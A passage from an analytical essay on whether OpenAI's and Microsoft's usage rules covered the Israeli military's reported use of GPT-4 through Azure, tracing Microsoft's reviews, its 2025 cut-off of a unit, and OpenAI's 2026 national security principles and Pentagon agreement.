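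There is also no proof of a forbidden use. The records show that the military used GPT-4 heavily but not what for, and much of that use could have been routine paperwork. Another reason for doubt is that Unit 8200, according to the March 2025 investigation, already had its own smaller language models that transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew and supported keyword searches. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the head of the military's language-model project, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic and not the dialects people speak. If he was right, GPT-4 was poorly suited to intercepted phone calls, and the military may have used it mainly for other things.

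Sources told the AP that it is extremely difficult to establish when an AI system has caused an error, because the military combines its output with so many other kinds of intelligence. It would therefore be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for a particular strike based on usage figures.

However, OpenAI had a part in these sales. It licensed its models to a company that sells to armed forces, and under their revenue-sharing arrangement it stood to gain when Azure customers used the models more. How much it earned from the Israeli military is unknown. OpenAI's limited knowledge of Azure customers also resulted from the arrangement it had agreed to. It could have asked for the right to audit military customers, or for Microsoft to be required to report them, but neither company has mentioned such a request.

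Emaan Haseem, an engineer whom Google fired over a protest against the war in Gaza, made a related complaint to the AP about a Google cloud system so separate that the company could not access or track the data on it. She said the aim seemed to be a design in which "we won't have to care about how our clients are using it". A licensing contract can also free a supplier from having to care how its clients use its product.

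By February 2025, OpenAI could no longer say it hadn't been told about the Israeli military's reported use of its products. +972 Magazine had asked it about that use and published the leaked figures on January 23, nearly four weeks before the AP's story. A report OpenAI released in February described how it acted on tips from other companies, including one from Meta that led it to ban accounts. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft what the Israeli military was doing with GPT-4, but there is no public sign that it did, and it has not said that it tried and failed.

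The most serious criticism is that OpenAI, assuming it did cite its policies to the AP, answered a question about the Israeli military with rules that the military had, as far as outsiders can tell, never accepted. This criticism holds regardless of what the military did with the model. Readers would naturally have concluded that the rules barred the military from using OpenAI's products to harm people. The first half of OpenAI's answer was accurate but irrelevant, and the second half was misleading unless its license with Microsoft contains terms that neither company has disclosed.

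### What the critics were criticizing

Few of the critics addressed OpenAI's answer directly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who was then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the AP that its findings were "the first confirmation" that militaries were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. She feared that technology companies would enable more "unethical and unlawful warfare". Her experience at OpenAI gives her comments some weight, but they were about commercial AI in general. They also go a little beyond the evidence, since the AP could not show which OpenAI models the military used or for which tasks.

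In January 2024, Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, criticized OpenAI by name over the rewrite of its policy and linked the policy to Gaza. But that was a year before anyone reported that the Israeli military was buying GPT-4.

The human rights groups mostly criticized parties other than OpenAI. Human Rights Watch published its paper five months before the AP's investigation. In March 2025, its researcher Zach Campbell spoke to +972 Magazine about the language model that Unit 8200 was building for itself, reportedly from 100 billion words of Arabic obtained partly through surveillance. He objected that the military was training it on "highly personal information, taken from people who are not suspected of any crime". Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, condemned the same project. Neither was responding to OpenAI, whose only role in that story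 was turning the unit down.

A few outlets did name OpenAI. Common Dreams came closest to challenging its answer by contrasting the denial with the removal of the military ban, though the order of events weakens that argument. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft & OpenAI allegedly aided Israeli targeting in Gaza* (2025) reproduced an article from Quds News Network, a Palestinian outlet, and listed it as an allegation against both companies, with OpenAI's denial included. In a separate entry, *Microsoft workers protest supplying of AI technology & cloud services*, the Centre wrote that an investigation had found OpenAI models "used as part of an Israeli military program to select bombing targets". That claim goes further than the AP's February evidence, which did not show that OpenAI's models had processed the material the military compared with its targeting systems.

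The most organized pressure was on Microsoft. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, wanted the company to stop selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Microsoft had fired one member, Hossam Nasr, in October 2024 after he helped organize an unauthorized vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. "Cloud and AI are the bombs and bullets of the 21st century," he told the AP. Microsoft was the obvious company to ask because it had the contract and could cut off the military's access to GPT-4 on Azure whether or not OpenAI's usage policies applied there.

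## What Microsoft and OpenAI changed afterwards

Microsoft first spoke publicly about its sales to the Israeli military on May 15, 2025, three months after the AP's investigation. In an unsigned statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it supplied Israel's Defense Ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation. The company said it had reviewed the allegations internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, the reviewers found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, according to the statement.

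Microsoft admitted that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. If the air-gapped systems in the leaked records ran on the military's own machines, the reviews did not cover them.

*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report, and would not say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but said the statement left many questions open. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University was struck that a company was dictating terms of use to a government at war. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it could use its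 tanks for.

Microsoft said that its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct bound Israel's Ministry of Defense, as they bind every customer. It did not mention OpenAI's usage policies. Microsoft's statement is the most direct public answer to whose rules applied to the Israeli purchases.

### The services Microsoft cut off

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit, widely identified as Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review and assigned it to the law firm Covington & Burling.

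On September 25, before that review was complete, Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the Defense Ministry. Its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company did so because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit. The reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

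It is not known whether OpenAI's models were among the disabled services. Smith referred only to "specific cloud storage and AI services and technologies", and Microsoft has not given more detail since. It also has not disclosed how many of the military's subscriptions it disabled, though its decision concerned only one unit.

Microsoft has never said that it found its services being used to choose targets, and its review method made such a finding unlikely. To protect the customer's privacy, the reviewers did not open any of the ministry's data and worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of material in the Netherlands, but they are much less likely to show how a language model processed one transcript or what an officer did next.

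The first review found no breach of Microsoft's terms. The second, a few months later, found enough within six weeks to justify a cut-off. Between the two, journalists had supplied specific allegations, and Smith thanked The Guardian for drawing on sources with information that Microsoft could not access. Hospitals and banks want their cloud supplier to keep out of their files, so Microsoft has good reason to promise that it will. But when the customer is an intelligence agency, that promise leaves Microsoft heavily dependent on leaks to learn of violations.

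### Microsoft's measures of June 2026

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry in June 2026, and Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported that it would tighten its controls on work with national security agencies. Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* sets out five measures:

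- Microsoft is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them.
- It will look again at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies, taking account of events such as a change in the scope of a project.
- It will give employees more guidance on what customers may do with its products and when to report a concern.
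- It has added a channel through which employees can report suspected misuse, anonymously if they wish.

The review before signing may be the most useful of these, because Microsoft can see little once a military starts using its services. The clearances also matter, because an employee cleared by a foreign government may learn things about a customer that he believes he cannot tell Microsoft. However, none of the measures would let Microsoft inspect what a military does with a model, and the company did not say what would make it refuse a contract.

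The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that Microsoft left staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary out of the report. Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance may have continued.

The ministry remains a customer, and Microsoft still lists language translation among the services it provides. In August 2026, a year after protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, organizers were still calling on the company to cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

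### OpenAI's new rules and its Pentagon agreement

OpenAI has not publicly linked any change in its rules to the reports about Israel. After revising its usage policies in January 2025, it did not change them again until October 29, 2025, when it adopted one set for all its products. The weapons clause, as archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, covers "weapons development, procurement, or use". A copy from that November also bars customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions "without human review", a rule that an army could claim to follow if its officers approved every strike.

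In February 2026, OpenAI began supplying the American military on a much larger scale. It first put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. At the end of the month, it agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three red lines for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

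The published contract language is looser than the red lines. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and it prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The surveillance clauses, which OpenAI strengthened on March 2, protect "U.S. persons and nationals", so they don't cover a foreigner whose calls the American military intercepts.

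OpenAI puts more weight on its practical controls. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety systems around them, and its security-cleared staff are involved. It can therefore check whether the Pentagon is crossing a red line and end the contract if so. OpenAI contrasted this with other laboratories that had relied mainly on usage policies, and argued that its approach "better protects against unacceptable use." The argument is sensible, but it undercuts OpenAI's response to the AP's questions about Israel a year earlier, which offered usage policies as the only safeguard.

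Outsiders cannot easily check how these controls work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, released through a freedom of information lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The text of the corresponding section is blacked out in the later contract for classified networks.

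### The Amnesty letter and the July principles

Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI in 2026 about militaries' use of its products. OpenAI (2026) replied on May 12, describing its usage policies, the training that makes its models refuse harmful requests, and the three red lines in its Pentagon contract. It said its restrictions "apply to users and deployments of OpenAI services". It mentioned neither Israel nor Azure, so it did not explain whether a model that Microsoft sells counts as an OpenAI service.

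On July 8, OpenAI published a fuller set of principles for national security work, drafted with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert. These don't mention Israel or Azure either. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles do not exclude intelligence work or offensive military operations as such. "Targeting-related uses are therefore not categorically disallowed", OpenAI writes, though systems that perform critical targeting functions require "heightened scrutiny".

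At first the principles were not part of the usage policies that customers accept. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the policies of late June with those of late July and found no material change. OpenAI added the principles to the policies in an update that took effect on November 20, 2026. Under the current version, customers may not use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This partly restores the approach OpenAI abandoned in January 2024, since the purpose alone triggers the rule, but OpenAI can now approve such uses.

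OpenAI's current policies do not include the phrase "communications surveillance", which closely described the reported Israeli use. The nearest equivalent is a ban on monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorization. The ban seems to cover intercepted phone calls, but OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions.

### Whether the new rules reach Azure

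Neither company has published anything indicating that these rules bind a military that buys from Microsoft. OpenAI's policies apply to "your use of OpenAI services", and *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the principles as covering OpenAI's own current and future partnerships. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. If that is still true, the principles do not cover the military's purchases on Azure.

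One clause in the November policies comes closer. It says that anyone who runs a service giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models must now get OpenAI's approval. Azure is such a service, but Microsoft sells the models under a license, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI hasn't approved. Even if the clause applies to Microsoft, it only requires approval for Microsoft's service and does not say that Microsoft's customers must follow OpenAI's rules.

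In April 2026, Microsoft announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announced terms give OpenAI no say over who buys its models on Azure or how they use them. The full contract may contain such a right, but neither company has said that it does. Under the amended agreement, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, so OpenAI should no longer earn a direct cut when an army uses its models on Azure. This makes OpenAI's position less awkward, but it also gives the company one less reason to ask about those customers.

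The rules would matter more if Israel bought from OpenAI directly, but no direct agreement with Israel's government or military had become public by early December 2026. In July, i24NEWS's *OpenAI expands to Israel* (2026) reported that OpenAI was creating its first commercial team for the country under a former Amazon executive. Sources close to the company disputed part of this in Globes' *OpenAI to manage Israel operations from abroad* (2026), saying OpenAI had no plans for an Israeli office or a manager responsible for Israel alone. Both outlets described an effort to sell to startups and technology companies, and neither mentioned a defense contract.

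OpenAI has announced comparable work elsewhere, including cybersecurity partnerships with countries such as Australia, Japan, France and Poland. In September, it offered Ukraine's government tools to defend civilian infrastructure. In November, OpenAI disclosed in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO had used as many as 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in a month. These announcements don't mention Israel, which suggests that OpenAI has no similar deal there, although a classified one might never be announced.

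### The Israeli workflow under the 2026 principles

Suppose Unit 8200 were OpenAI's own customer and wanted to use its models on the imaginary call from Gaza in which one man gives another directions to a house. OpenAI would first have to accept the unit as a partner. It says being an American ally is not enough, and that it will also consider democratic governance, respect for human rights and meaningful oversight. Assume OpenAI accepts the unit.

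OpenAI rules out only "domestic" mass surveillance, which it defines as a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". It does not define jurisdiction, so it is unclear whether the rule covers Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Israel says it gave up control of Gaza when it withdrew in 2005. Many international lawyers say it kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the border, and its troops have since returned. The argument for jurisdiction is stronger in the West Bank, much of which the Israeli army governs directly.

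| Step | If Gaza is outside Israel's jurisdiction | If Gaza is within it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and storing the calls | Allowed, as foreign intelligence | Barred if "unauthorized or unconstrained" |
| Transcribing and translating them | Allowed | Barred on the same condition |
| Searching them for directions or suspects | Allowed, if the software does not itself decide who is a militant | Barred on the same condition |
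| Cross-checking the results with targeting systems | Allowed, after heightened scrutiny | Unclear, because the data may come from barred surveillance |
| Approving the strike | Unclear | Unclear |

Collecting calls does not require an OpenAI model, but whether the collection is permitted affects whether the later steps are. Translating a call does not involve a decision about the speaker, so the objection to it under these principles is that the call was collected through mass surveillance. Even if Gaza is within Israel's jurisdiction, Israel could answer that its own laws and military orders authorize the interception, and OpenAI does not explain whose authorization counts.

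Searching becomes riskier if the software labels people. OpenAI does not support systems that "make or automatically trigger" decisions affecting an identifiable person's safety. A program that added the man giving directions directly to a target list would break this rule wherever he lived, but a program that showed his words to an analyst would not.

The last step depends on how carefully officers review each target, which the Israeli military and its critics dispute. OpenAI requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. The system fails this test if officers spend seconds on a name, as some told reporters, but probably passes if they examine each target independently, as the military maintains. The rule is better than one that only requires a human to be involved, but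 to apply it OpenAI would need figures the military has not published.

OpenAI also refuses to support war crimes and gross violations of human rights. That rule could bar every step in the table, but to apply it, someone at OpenAI would have to judge the conduct of the war.

On the reading most favorable to Israel, OpenAI's current rules would let an approved partner do nearly everything in the reported workflow. Its February 2025 rules prohibited communications surveillance and did not limit the ban to a government's own territory. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians has no such limit either, and Microsoft used it to cut off an Israeli unit. Microsoft's published rule is now stricter than OpenAI's for a military spying across a border.

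### Whether militaries should have these models at all

OpenAI defends supplying militaries by arguing that authoritarian states will use AI in war whatever American companies do, and that democracies "should not be left without these tools". In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company adds that AI can help protect people, deter adversaries and prevent conflict. It also argues that elected governments, not a few private companies, should settle the hard tradeoffs over force and privacy, provided those governments are accountable to their publics and act within the law.

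Even some of OpenAI's critics share the worry about private power. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was troubling for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". But a government's accountability to its public protects that public, and Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote out the government that intercepts their calls. Neither can anyone else under foreign surveillance, which is why the word "domestic" matters so much in OpenAI's principles.

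In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (June 16, 2026), a coalition of organizations and individuals urged states to stop using AI, including large language models, to choose military targets, and urged them to disclose how they use AI in combat. They asked companies to refuse contracts with militaries that commit "possible violations of international law". They accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and said that Microsoft, among others, may have helped supply the data systems the Israeli government used there. They mentioned OpenAI only for its Pentagon agreement.

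The signatories reject the safeguard at the center of OpenAI's principles. In their view, neither a human in the loop nor a guardrail in a model can currently prevent the harm, because software produces targets too fast for people to review them properly. The Israeli officers' accounts of targets being approved in seconds support this fear, but they do not establish that every use must end that way. A military could in principle slow its approvals down. The signatories' demand on companies is also very broad, since few armies at war avoid "possible" violations.

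Their argument about the supply chain is harder for OpenAI to dismiss. They hold every company responsible, from those "licensing and training" models to those storing data. Citing the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, they say that a company merely linked to an abuse must still use its leverage to stop it. By that standard, OpenAI would have to press Microsoft to cut off the military's access if the military was misusing OpenAI's models, even though Microsoft had made the sale.
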